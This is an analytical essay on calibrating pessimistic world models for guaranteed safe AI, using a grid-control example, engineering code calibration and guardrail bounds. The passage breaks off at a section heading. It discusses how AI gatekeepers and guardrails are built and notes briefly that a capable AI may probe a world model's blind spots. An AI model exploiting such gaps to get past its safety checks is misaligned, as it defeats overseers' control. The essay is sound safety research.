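# Whether reliability-based calibration can set the pessimism of AI safety world models

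## What would it mean to calibrate the pessimism of an AI safety model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe, roughly as engineers make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Developers must show quantitatively that the risk of harm is low enough before anyone switches the system on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the family by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

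These proposals require a pessimistic world model, meaning one deliberately biased towards predicting harm, but they include no rule for how strong the bias should be. Structural engineers face a question that looks much the same when they decide how much stronger a beam should be than its expected load requires. They choose a failure probability that society can accept, then work back from it to the margins in the building code. Calibrating the pessimism of an AI safety model would mean choosing an acceptable probability of harm and working back from it to the amount of pessimism.

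### An AI on the power grid

An electricity grid works only while supply matches demand from moment to moment. Suppose an AI balances the grid for one region, deciding every five minutes how much each power station and battery should feed in. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, lists grid balancing among the areas where guaranteed safe AI might be demonstrated early. The document is the founding thesis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body.

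The world model for this region would include power demand, wind, line capacity, how often equipment trips and what happens when it does. Without this model, a verifier could only check rules about the AI's own outputs, such as a limit on how much power it may order from one plant. People care about blackouts, and whether an order leads to one depends on the grid.

The safety specification might require the probability of a blackout on any one evening to stay below 1 in 100,000. Dalrymple suggests a subtler version that counts only harm a person suffers under the AI controller and would have avoided if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have cut the line anyway, the resulting blackout would not count against the controller.

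Dalrymple and colleagues write π for the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and m for the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1. For the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the probability of a blackout. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The weakest verifiers are ad hoc tests, and the strongest produce a proof short enough for people to read and check. When a check fails, the system can switch to a backup policy, which performs somewhat worse but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple calls the safeguard that does this checking a "gatekeeper".

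### Why the guarantee is only as good as the model

The expression ψ(π, m) refers to the model m, not the real grid. If the model omits the possibility that gas pipes freeze in a cold winter, even a flawless proof applies only to a region where pipes never freeze.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model error weakens a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller takes 288 steps a day. With ε at 1 in 1,000, even a perfect proof guarantees only about a 75% probability of safety for a single day. With ε at 1 in a million, the guarantee is 99.97% for a day but about 90% for a year. Someone has to supply ε separately, because it cannot be derived from the proof.

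One objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The second reply seems weaker, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form no human can audit.

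Current practice still falls short of this. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned world models have become good at prediction, but uncertainty bounds, operating assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside the models. Such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, but a safety argument depends on how worsening visibility changes the risk, which is a causal question.

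This is why the world model is meant to be pessimistic. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, it should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. An overapproximation includes everything that could really happen and may also include some things that could not. If the controller's plan is safe in a model that understates a line's capacity, it should also be safe at the true capacity, as long as extra capacity never makes matters worse.

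### Two kinds of uncertainty, and where pessimism enters

Bayesian uncertainty is the kind that can be expressed in probabilities. For example, years of records let an analyst put odds on the demand for power on a January evening and revise them as the weather forecast changes. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind to which nobody can assign a single probability. An analyst can list ways that thousands of households with new car chargers might respond to an untried pricing scheme, but any exact odds would be invented. Dalrymple adds a technical reason for taking Knightian uncertainty seriously: some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even "treat every case as equally likely" has no definite meaning.

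The formal definition allows both kinds. The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the verifier must then check the specification against every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for human behaviour, where it may not be possible to build a model that is both accurate and readable.

Choosing how wide to make the set means choosing how pessimistic to be. Suppose the AI proposes to shut a gas plant for one evening, and a blackout follows only if the one remaining line fails. Engineers' estimates of the chance of failure range from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the set stops at 1 in 200,000, the plan meets the limit of 1 in 100,000, but if it extends to 1 in 20,000, the verifier refuses the plan. Greater skill at proving theorems would not settle which set to use.

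If the model has too little pessimism, the verifier can certify harmful actions, and the certificate may lead the operators to relax their other precautions. Too much pessimism makes the verifier refuse useful actions. In the extreme case, the set contains every conceivable world, so for any order it includes a world in which that order ends in a blackout, and the verifier refuses every order.

Refusal has its own dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car is not safe, and a power grid has to keep running too. When the gatekeeper refuses an action, a backup policy takes over, perhaps burning more gas or holding more plants in reserve. A gatekeeper that refuses too much would also lose customers to unguarded controllers. Dalrymple holds that a system's safety matters only if people will accept it in place of less safe alternatives, and his account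 of how rival developers might agree to the scheme requires it to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting the rate of safety violations alongside the share of plans that the system rejected or shortened. Those two numbers would show the trade-off for a given grid controller. Choosing a point on that trade-off still requires judging how much risk is tolerable.

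### The engineers' answer

A beam that will carry ten tonnes, built to carry fifteen, has a safety factor of 1.5. For a long time builders set such factors by experience and habit. Code calibration gives them a stated basis: a committee chooses a target failure probability, studies how much real loads and strengths scatter, and adjusts the factors until structures designed with them come close to the target. (The working parts are partial safety factors and a measure called the reliability index.)

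Reliability-based calibration is attractive for AI because it separates two questions that are otherwise muddled together. The first is how much risk is acceptable, which is for the public to decide, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to settle it through collective deliberation. The second is how much margin achieves that level of risk, a technical question that guaranteed safe AI has no procedure for answering.

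AI safety work has already borrowed the idea of a safety margin from engineering. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current version of a model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, citing the safety factors used for physical structures. Where a large margin is impractical, it suggests more frequent inspections and extra process controls. But this margin is a gap in test performance, not a quantity calculated from a failure probability. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) came closer to the engineers' reasoning in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda drawn from a conference of more than 100 participants. They wrote that better measurement of AI risk would reduce the need for large safety margins, but judged that existing methods could not yet support strong quantitative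 assurances about the most advanced systems.

### What the bridge figures show

Dalrymple and colleagues make the comparison with civil engineering themselves. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

An estimated 87 to 222 American bridges fail each year, and Montalvo and Cook's *Validating Common Collapse Conjectures in U.S. Bridges* uses inspection data on more than 610,000 bridges. Together these give a failure rate of roughly 0.14% to 0.36% per decade, which supports the modern figure.

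The older figure is less reliable. It comes from a popular history of the Brooklyn Bridge, which gives a figure of about forty collapses a year, or about one for every four bridges built. That may be a ratio of collapses to new construction rather than the share of one decade's bridges that fell. Taken literally, it also implies that only about 160 bridges were built each year, which looks low for a country that was building railways quickly at the time.

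It is also unclear whether theory made the difference. *Bridge Disasters in America*, published in 1887, also reports at least forty collapses a year, and attributes nearly all of them to defects that efficient inspection would easily detect. In the modern American record, no era of construction stands out as more prone to failure, and changes in design specifications and maintenance rules show no significant effect on the failure rate. Water causes more than half of the collapses, and a safety margin on girder strength does little when a river washes out the foundations.

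So the comparison supports the modest claim that an engineering field can reach very low failure rates and count failures well enough to know it. It is poor evidence for calibration in particular, because engineers began to calibrate whole codes against a target probability only about a century after the 1870s. By then, steel had replaced iron and inspection had become routine.

### The state of the work

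The main funded attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has moved away from the grid. ARIA's 2024 thesis planned three strands of work (tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications), leading to a gatekeeper whose value would be demonstrated in at least one narrow domain. In November 2025 the agency changed direction. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that the most advanced AI models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and that he now expected many of the capabilities planned for the machine-learning strand to arrive without it. ARIA stopped choosing a team for that strand.

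A new thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026 under a new director, Ammann. It cancels the machine-learning strand, moves the £18 million meant for it into tools, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and emphasises making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027.

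The programme still lists energy dispatch as a possible later application and still aims to handle Knightian uncertainty. But a proof about a firewall needs a much smaller world model than a proof about a grid, so the programme may not need to decide soon how pessimistic a model should be. The new thesis includes research on how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk, but no method for turning the chosen level into a degree of pessimism.

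A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published work that calibrates the pessimism of an AI safety world model the way engineers calibrate a building code. Several recent papers address parts of this problem.

*CENTRY* (2026) starts from a total allowed failure probability, as a building code does, and divides it among three components of risk and all the time steps ahead. If an operator tolerates a 1% chance of any breach over 100 steps, each component gets an allowance of about 1 in 30,000 at each step. The forecast risk must stay below that allowance by at least the forecaster's calibration error, so the method works only if someone already knows that error to better than 1 in 30,000.

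Conformal methods take a model's past prediction errors and widen its forecasts until they would have covered, say, 95% of outcomes. The coverage carries over to new cases if those are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that shuffling old and new together would make no statistical difference. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies this approach to control with a learned model trained to be most accurate on the variables that matter most for safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a safety filter during operation as estimates of the model's error change. It reports better safety in simulation and on hardware, but states that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee. Conformal methods set the width of the margin from a chosen probability, which is close to what calibration requires. But this is the probability of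 a wrong forecast, and a grid model could be right on 95% of evenings and wrong on the few that end in blackouts.

An older paper suggests why the gap has lasted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found little work that adapts the general techniques of system safety engineering to AI. She also notes that hardware engineers judge a component by measured random failures, whereas software fails systematically, so software engineers pursue a target failure probability through increasingly rigorous methods of construction. An AI grid controller is software. (The two fields do already meet in the opposite direction: in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), AI agents carry out the engineers' calculations.)

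Whether the engineers' method could fill the gap depends on five points at which an AI system differs from a building:

- Failure data. Code committees can draw on long records of loads and material strengths, and AI safety has little that compares.
- Adversaries. Wind does not search a building for its weakest joint, but an attacker or a capable AI system may search for the cases that a world model gets wrong.
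- Changing conditions. A margin fitted to last year's grid may not suit next year's, particularly if AI systems are among the things changing it.
- Unlimited harm. The loss from one collapsed building has a ceiling, and for the worst AI failures nobody knows where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.
- Untestable verifiers. A laboratory can load a beam until it breaks. No one can let catastrophes happen to find out whether a verifier would have stopped them.

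## How do engineers derive safety factors from a target failure probability?

To design a roof beam, an engineer looks up a load and a material strength in the building code, multiplies the load by one factor, divides the strength by another, and makes the beam large enough that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. The engineer rarely calculates the beam's probability of failure, because the committee that wrote the code already used probability theory to set the factors.

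### From failure to a reliability index

A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer does its job. Engineers describe it with a function g of the uncertain quantities, which is positive while the structure holds and negative once it has failed. For a beam with strength R under load Q, the simplest choice is g = R − Q. Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, uses a fuller version:

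g = zR − (G + Q)

Here G is the permanent load, mostly the structure's own weight, and Q is a variable load such as snow, wind or people. The designer chooses z, for example the cross-sectional area of the beam. A larger z makes failure less likely and the beam more expensive.

Nobody knows in advance how strong a particular beam will be or how much snow will fall on it, so R, G and Q are random variables. The failure probability P_F is the probability that g falls below zero. Because the probabilities of interest are so small, engineers convert them into the reliability index:

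β = −Φ⁻¹(P_F)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. A β of 3.1 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, a β of 3.7 to about 1 in 10,000, and a β of 4.3 to about 1 in 100,000. In this range, making failure ten times less likely raises β by roughly half a unit.

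### One beam, worked through

Suppose the beam's strength and the largest load it meets in a year both have lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the standard deviation of the logarithm be 0.15 for strength and 0.30 for load. These values are realistic; Köhler uses nearly the same ones in the course slides *Target Reliability II* to show where target reliabilities come from.

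The beam fails when ln R − ln Q is negative. That difference is itself normally distributed. Its mean is the logarithm of the ratio of the two medians, and its standard deviation is √(0.15² + 0.30²), or about 0.335. The reliability index is therefore

β = ln(median strength / median load) / √(0.15² + 0.30²)

To design for a target, the engineer solves this equation for the ratio. A target of 3.8 requires a median strength about 3.6 times the median load, and a target of 4.8 requires about 5.0 times. The stricter target requires 40% more strength and reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 90, from 7 in 100,000 to 8 in 10 million. The reduction is this large only if the lognormal curves still hold far out in their tails.

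### Reading the factors off the design point

A design code turns that ratio into separate rules for loads and materials. It starts from characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious for the quantities that vary most. For strength, the usual choice is the value that 95% of specimens exceed. For a variable load, it is the value that the yearly maximum has a 2% chance of exceeding. Permanent loads vary little, so the median is enough. Partial safety factors supply the rest of the margin.

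Engineers divide that margin between load and strength using the design point, which is the most likely combination of load and strength that would bring the beam exactly to failure. To find it, they rescale each variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The design point is then the point on the failure boundary nearest the origin, and its distance from the origin is β.

In the example with a target of 3.8, the load at the design point is 3.4 standard deviations above its median, and the strength is 1.7 below its median. These distances combine to 3.8 by the Pythagorean theorem. The load's share is larger because it is more uncertain than the strength. If this beam fails, the most likely cause is a rare load on a moderately weak beam.

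The partial safety factor for load is its value at the design point divided by its characteristic value. For strength the division goes the other way. The results are:

| Target β | Load at design point (× median) | Strength at design point (× median) | Load factor | Strength factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 2.77 | 0.78 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 4.8 | 3.63 | 0.72 | 1.96 | 1.08 |

The strength factor is close to 1 because the characteristic strength is already nearly as low as the strength at the design point.

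An older shortcut calculated β by dividing the mean of g by its standard deviation. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 study by Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues for the US National Bureau of Standards, explains that the resulting β depends on how the engineer writes the limit state. For the first beam above, the shortcut gives a β of about 4.1 if failure is written as R − Q < 0 and about 3.6 if it is written as ln(R/Q) < 0, though both describe the same event. Measuring the distance to the failure boundary removes this ambiguity. Where the boundary is curved, the usual method replaces it with a flat one that touches it at the design point, which introduces a small error.

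### From one beam to a whole code

Those factors suit one beam. A code has to cover a vast range of structures with a few factors, so no set of factors can hit the target exactly everywhere. Sørensen describes seven steps for finding a good compromise:

1. Define the scope. The committee decides which structures and types of failure the code will cover.
2. Set the objective, normally a target reliability.
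3. Choose the format. This includes the number of factors and whether, say, the factor for steel may depend on the type of load. A short list of factors is easier to use, but a longer one wastes less material.
4. Identify the typical failure modes and model the uncertainties. The committee writes a limit state for each mode, estimates how often it arises in practice and selects probability distributions for loads and strengths.
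5. Define a measure of closeness, which scores how far a set of factors leaves the designs from the target.
6. Compute the factors with the best score.
7. Verify the result. The committee adjusts the computed factors in the light of engineering judgement and tradition.

The usual measure in step 5 is a weighted sum of squares. The committee looks for the factors that minimise

Σ w_j (β_j − β_target)²

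where j runs over the design situations, β_j is the reliability index that the factors produce in situation j, and w_j reflects how common or important that situation is. For each trial set of factors, a computer sizes every structure as a designer following the code would, calculates its β and adds up the misses.

This formula scores a structure that exceeds the target reliability no better than one that falls equally short of it. It also allows some situations to miss the target as long as the total score is good. Sørensen notes that a committee can penalise shortfalls more heavily or set a minimum reliability for every situation.

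His worked calibration covers 54 equally weighted design situations, which combine three materials, two kinds of variable load and nine proportions of variable to permanent load. "Environmental" load comes from sources such as wind and snow, and "imposed" load comes from a building's occupants and contents. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Quantity | Coefficient of variation | Factor at β = 3.8 | Factor at β = 4.3 | Factor at β = 4.8 |
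|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental load | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Imposed load | 0.20 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Steel strength | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Concrete strength | 0.15 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Timber strength | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

Raising the target from 3.8 to 4.8 increases the environmental load factor by 32% and the steel factor by less than 5%. As with the single beam, this is because a higher target moves the design point further from the centre, mostly in the quantities with the widest spread. Steel strength varies little, so exceptionally weak steel contributes little to the most likely failure. The distribution Sørensen uses for variable loads also has a long upper tail, so each equal increase in the target adds more load than the one before.

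A lower target failure probability therefore adds the most margin to the quantity that engineers can predict least well. The size of that margin depends heavily on the shape they assume for the tail of its probability distribution, where observations are scarce.

### Where the target comes from

None of this determines what β should be. Vrouwenvelder (2023) reports in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* that codes contained no formal targets before 1970 and began to include them only after about 1985. Committees can choose a target in three ways.

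The first is expert judgement, which committees once used to set the safety factor itself. A code might limit the stress in a member to 60% of the stress at which the material yields, a safety factor of 5/3. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood writes that no one knew what risk of failure such a factor implied. He thinks the approach works well while a technology is stable or evolves slowly, because code writers have time to learn from experience.

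Engineers still relied on judgement after they began using probabilities to derive safety factors. An early proposal for steel buildings set the target failure probability for connections about 300 times lower than for beams and columns, because a failed connection does great damage and a stronger one costs little. Ellingwood and colleagues describe the figure of 300 as arbitrary.

The second way is to match the reliability that accepted older codes provide. The classic example is the 1980 study, which calculated β for structural members that just satisfied the American rules of 1979, to set one group of load factors for every building material. For occupancy loads combined with the building's own weight, typical values were 2.5 for steel beams and 2.8 for concrete beams. With snow in place of occupancy loads, they were 2.9 and 3.1. The values ranged from about 1.5 for a steel beam in Los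 Angeles under earthquake loads to 7.4 for an inspected brick wall.

Taken literally, a reliability index (β) of 7.4 for a brick wall means a failure probability of 7 in 100 trillion, which is not credible. Such failure probabilities are notional and are useful for comparing one design with another.

From this survey Ellingwood and colleagues chose three targets, all for a period of 50 years:

| Loads combined with the building's own weight | Target β | Notional failure probability over 50 years |
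|---|---|---|
| Occupancy or snow | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| Occupancy and wind | 2.5 | about 1 in 160 |
| Occupancy and earthquake | 1.75 | about 1 in 25 |

The researchers kept the lower reliabilities that existing practice implied for wind and earthquakes, even though the value for earthquakes was the lowest of all. They suspected that the true reliability was higher than calculated, since their model left out, for example, the wind load that cladding carries. Buildings also did not seem to be having problems.

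The best calculated factor for permanent load was about 1.1, but the authors used 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept a number that low. For steel beams alone, the best factors were 2.10 for occupancy load and 2.32 for snow. To keep the code simple, the authors used 1.6 for both loads in all materials and compensated by reducing the strength that designers could count on.

Despite these compromises, reliability became more uniform. For a representative set of steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones. The factors entered the American load standard in 1982 and, according to NIST's retrospective, were essentially unchanged in the 1998 edition.

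Matching a new building code to an old one works because it relies on evidence from many existing buildings whose safety people already accept. It gives the new code the old code's average level of safety but doesn't show that this level was right. Guaranteed safe AI has no accepted older code to match.

The third way is cost-benefit analysis. A structure should be strengthened until a little more spending would cost more than it saves in expected losses. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, publishes a table of targets derived largely in this way. The values in JCSS's *Target Reliability* are for one year, with the approximate failure probability in brackets:

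| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences of failure | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The middle cell, 4.2, is the most common case. To choose a column, the designer adds the direct cost of a failure to the cost of construction and divides the total by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below about 2, as for a silo or a mast. They are moderate from 2 to 5, as for offices and apartments, and large from 5 to 10, as for major bridges, hospitals and theatres. Above 10, if the loss is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis,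 which might show that the structure should not be built.

The cost of safety affects the target β more than the consequences of failure do. Moving from the top row to the bottom raises β by about 1, while moving from the left column to the right raises it by 0.5 to 0.7. JCSS also recommends a lower target β where loads or strengths are very uncertain, with a coefficient of variation above 40%, because high reliability then becomes too expensive. This makes economic sense for earthquakes but would be hard to accept for AI, where great uncertainty is the reason for wanting a pessimistic model.

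Cost-benefit analysis and matching can produce very different targets. *Serviceability limit state target reliability for concrete structures* (Way, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) examines targets for failures that make a structure less usable without endangering anyone. For these failures, the published yearly targets from the two methods differ by as much as 1.6 in β, which can mean a fiftyfold difference in failure probability. Way and colleagues also found no literature explaining how anyone had done the matching. When they repeated the cost-benefit analysis with more realistic failure costs, the results supported the matched value of 2.9, so in this case existing practice had been closer to the economic optimum than the generic cost-benefit analysis.

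### The Eurocodes in 2026

The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, are being revised. LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory, lists 18 March 2026 as the publication date of the latest version of EN 1990, which sets the safety rules for all the other Eurocodes.

*EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, describes a β of 3.8 over 50 years as the central reference value, though national authorities make the final choice. If failures in different years are independent, the equivalent for a single year is 4.7. This permits a failure probability about ten times lower than the 4.2 that JCSS gives for the most common case. A German study had already published the values 4.7 and 3.8 in 1981.

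The recommended load factors are still 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable loads. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested them on 810 design equations covering the main materials and loads. Under the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average β was 3.74, very near the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. The least safe designs have a notional failure probability more than 2,000 times that of the safest, although all of them follow the same code.

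Much of this scatter arises because a single factor of 1.50 covers wind, snow and imposed loads. Calibrating a separate factor for each gave 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed loads, while the factor for permanent loads fell to 1.19. The standard deviation of β across the design situations dropped from 0.46 to 0.24.

The new Eurocode did not adopt these numbers. The committee's members knew the optimum under their own model but trusted the track record of existing buildings more. Formichi quotes the reasons from a 2024 background report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

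Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) found in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries already overstate the loads. When the calculation includes this margin, the existing safety factors meet the target failure probability. A calibration that ignores it would add a second margin and waste material. An AI world model could likewise become too pessimistic if several teams each added some pessimism to their own part without telling the others.

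*Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors in fib Model Code 2020* (2025) examines a model code for concrete structures that already uses different factors for different types of load, and reports that this makes reliability more uniform.

### What the method needs

Anyone who wanted to calibrate the pessimism of a world model in this way would have to find a counterpart for each of these inputs:

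- A limit state: a function that separates failure from success for every type of failure the code covers.
- Probability distributions for all the uncertain quantities, including their tails and the error in the engineers' own models.
- A reference period, such as one year or 50 years, over which the failure probability applies.
- A representative set of design situations, with weights for how common or important each one is.
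- A target reliability, backed by expert judgement, an accepted older practice or an estimate of what failure and extra safety would cost.
- Adjustable factors, attached to characteristic values that everyone defines in the same way.
- A measure of closeness that states how bad it is to miss the target in either direction.
- Separate controls on gross human error, such as design checks and site inspections, because neither the JCSS targets nor EN 1990 allows for it.
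- A track record against which to check the computed factors before anyone relies on them.

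## What sets the pessimism of a world model, and can it be tied to a failure probability?

Calibrating a world model the way a committee calibrates a building code requires a parameter to adjust. In a building code, that parameter is the partial safety factor. Proposals for pessimistic AI contain several candidates, and theorems tie two of them to a probability of failure.

### One plan, four theories

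Take again the grid controller's plan to shut a gas plant for one evening, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of a blackout. Suppose past data leave four theories of how the grid behaves. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior weight, which is its share of belief.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of a blackout if the plant shuts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 in 500,000 |
| B | 30% | 1 in 200,000 |
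| C | 8% | 1 in 20,000 |
| D | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |

The weighted average risk is about 1 in 115,000, so a verifier that averages approves the plan. But if theory C is true, the real risk is five times the limit. A pessimistic verifier uses the highest risk given by any theory it includes, so it approves the plan if it includes only A and B but rejects it if it also includes C.

### Sets, tolerances and penalties

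The most direct method is for analysts to write down the set themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by safety, and the top level needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. A limit on the size of the AI's orders can meet that standard, but a limit on blackouts cannot. They expect real systems to mix levels, treating sensors strictly and social behaviour more loosely, but analysts must still judge how wide to make the set.

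Robust Markov decision processes replace some of that judgement with statistics. A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In the robust version, every probability has an error tolerance, and the planner looks for the actions that do best under the worst values within those tolerances. The tolerances control how pessimistic the model is, and analysts can set them from data. The more often analysts have seen a transition, the narrower the interval that covers its true probability with, say, 99% confidence.

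This comes close to what engineers do, but Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the method requires approximate knowledge of every transition, so someone must already have observed each failure that the planner is supposed to avoid. A complex world also rarely returns to exactly the same state. Removing the tolerance and assuming the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good in experiments from 2003 that they cite.

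*SAGE* (2026), a guardrail for generative AI, applies the worst-case idea to five possible responses, from giving a normal answer to starting an incident procedure. It scores each response by its highest expected loss over all probability distributions consistent with calibrated evidence and with "declared shift tolerances", which allow for changed conditions. Someone has to declare those tolerances, so part of the pessimism is still chosen without a rule.

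Developers can instead train several models on the same data and subtract from a plan's predicted reward a penalty proportional to how much the models disagree about the plan. The penalty's multiplier sets the pessimism by determining how much reward a plan loses for a given amount of disagreement, but it isn't tied to a failure probability. Models that share an error will also agree about it, so the penalty won't reflect that error.

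### The coverage parameter

Cohen and Hutter let the agent's own beliefs determine the set. Their agent is an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that learns to collect reward. It starts with a prior weight for each model in an enormous list of world models and updates the weights as it observes the world. At every step, it adds models to the set, most plausible first, until their combined weight exceeds a share b of the total. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. In the grid example, setting the coverage parameter b to 0.85 includes theories A and B, 0.95 adds C, and 0.99 adds D.

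An agent like this would seldom try anything new, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, can act in its place. The agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

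The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, including a catastrophe that the designers do not know how to define. The chance that the agent, acting on its own, ever becomes the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − b) / w

Here w is the prior weight of a "doomsday" model, which matches reality exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof requires the agent to keep considering the doomsday model. Until the event happens, this model makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can favour one over the other. As long as the agent considers it, any plan that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent must choose a better plan or hand over to the mentor. But an unlucky run of data could push the doomsday model's weight down to 1 − b or lower, and the agent may then stop considering it. Doob's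 inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the chance of the true model's weight ever falling to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. Until the event happens, the doomsday model's weight changes in the same proportion, so the chance that it falls from its starting value w to 1 − b is at most (1 − b)/w.

This is the kind of link that calibration needs, because the designer can solve for b given a target failure probability and a value for w. If w is 10⁻⁶ and the target is 10⁻⁵, 1 − b must be 10⁻¹¹, so b is 0.99999999999. For the paper's illustrative "95% pessimistic" agent, the bound is 0.05/w. Unless w exceeds 5%, that bound is at least 1 and doesn't limit the failure probability.

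Engineers also know roughly how much extra strength a safer design needs, which is 40% in the beam example. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run their agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, but they have no figure for how long this takes. In their toy example, the agent does better than its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of b.

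They argue informally that in complicated worlds a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that is more than 99% certain, and that people miss many such patterns. That seems plausible at 99%, but at the value of b calculated above, a pattern would have to be certain to within 1 in 100 billion, and few patterns in a power grid are that certain.

### The plausibility cutoff

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a guardrail that judges actions proposed by another agent. The aim is a system that is provably unlikely to take a harmful action. Bengio explains this aim for a wider audience in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

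They picture the competing theories as a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule the right member. Going by the most worried member would be safe but would give a veto to people with very implausible theories. So the guardrail uses the judgment of the most worried member whose theory is plausible enough.

The plausibility cutoff α sets how plausible a theory must be for the guardrail to include it. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and includes a theory if its weight, divided by the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, is at least α. This ratio is 8/98, or about 0.08, for theory C and 0.02 for D. With a cutoff of 0.1, the guardrail therefore includes only A and B and allows the plan to shut the gas plant. With a cutoff of 0.05, it also includes C and rejects the plan.

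The bound has one condition:

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's harm estimate is at or above the true risk for every action at every time. This is again because the true theory's weight probably never falls far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior weight. That bound is more than α, so the guardrail always includes the true theory in its estimate.

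The guardrail also has a threshold C and rejects any action whose estimated harm exceeds it. A designer can work out an overall failure probability from δ and C, because the chance of any harm over n approved actions is at most δ + nC. The grid controller makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the target failure probability is 1 in 10,000 for a year, split equally between the two terms, then δ is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and C is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. If the true theory has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, α must be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

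### The exploding bandit

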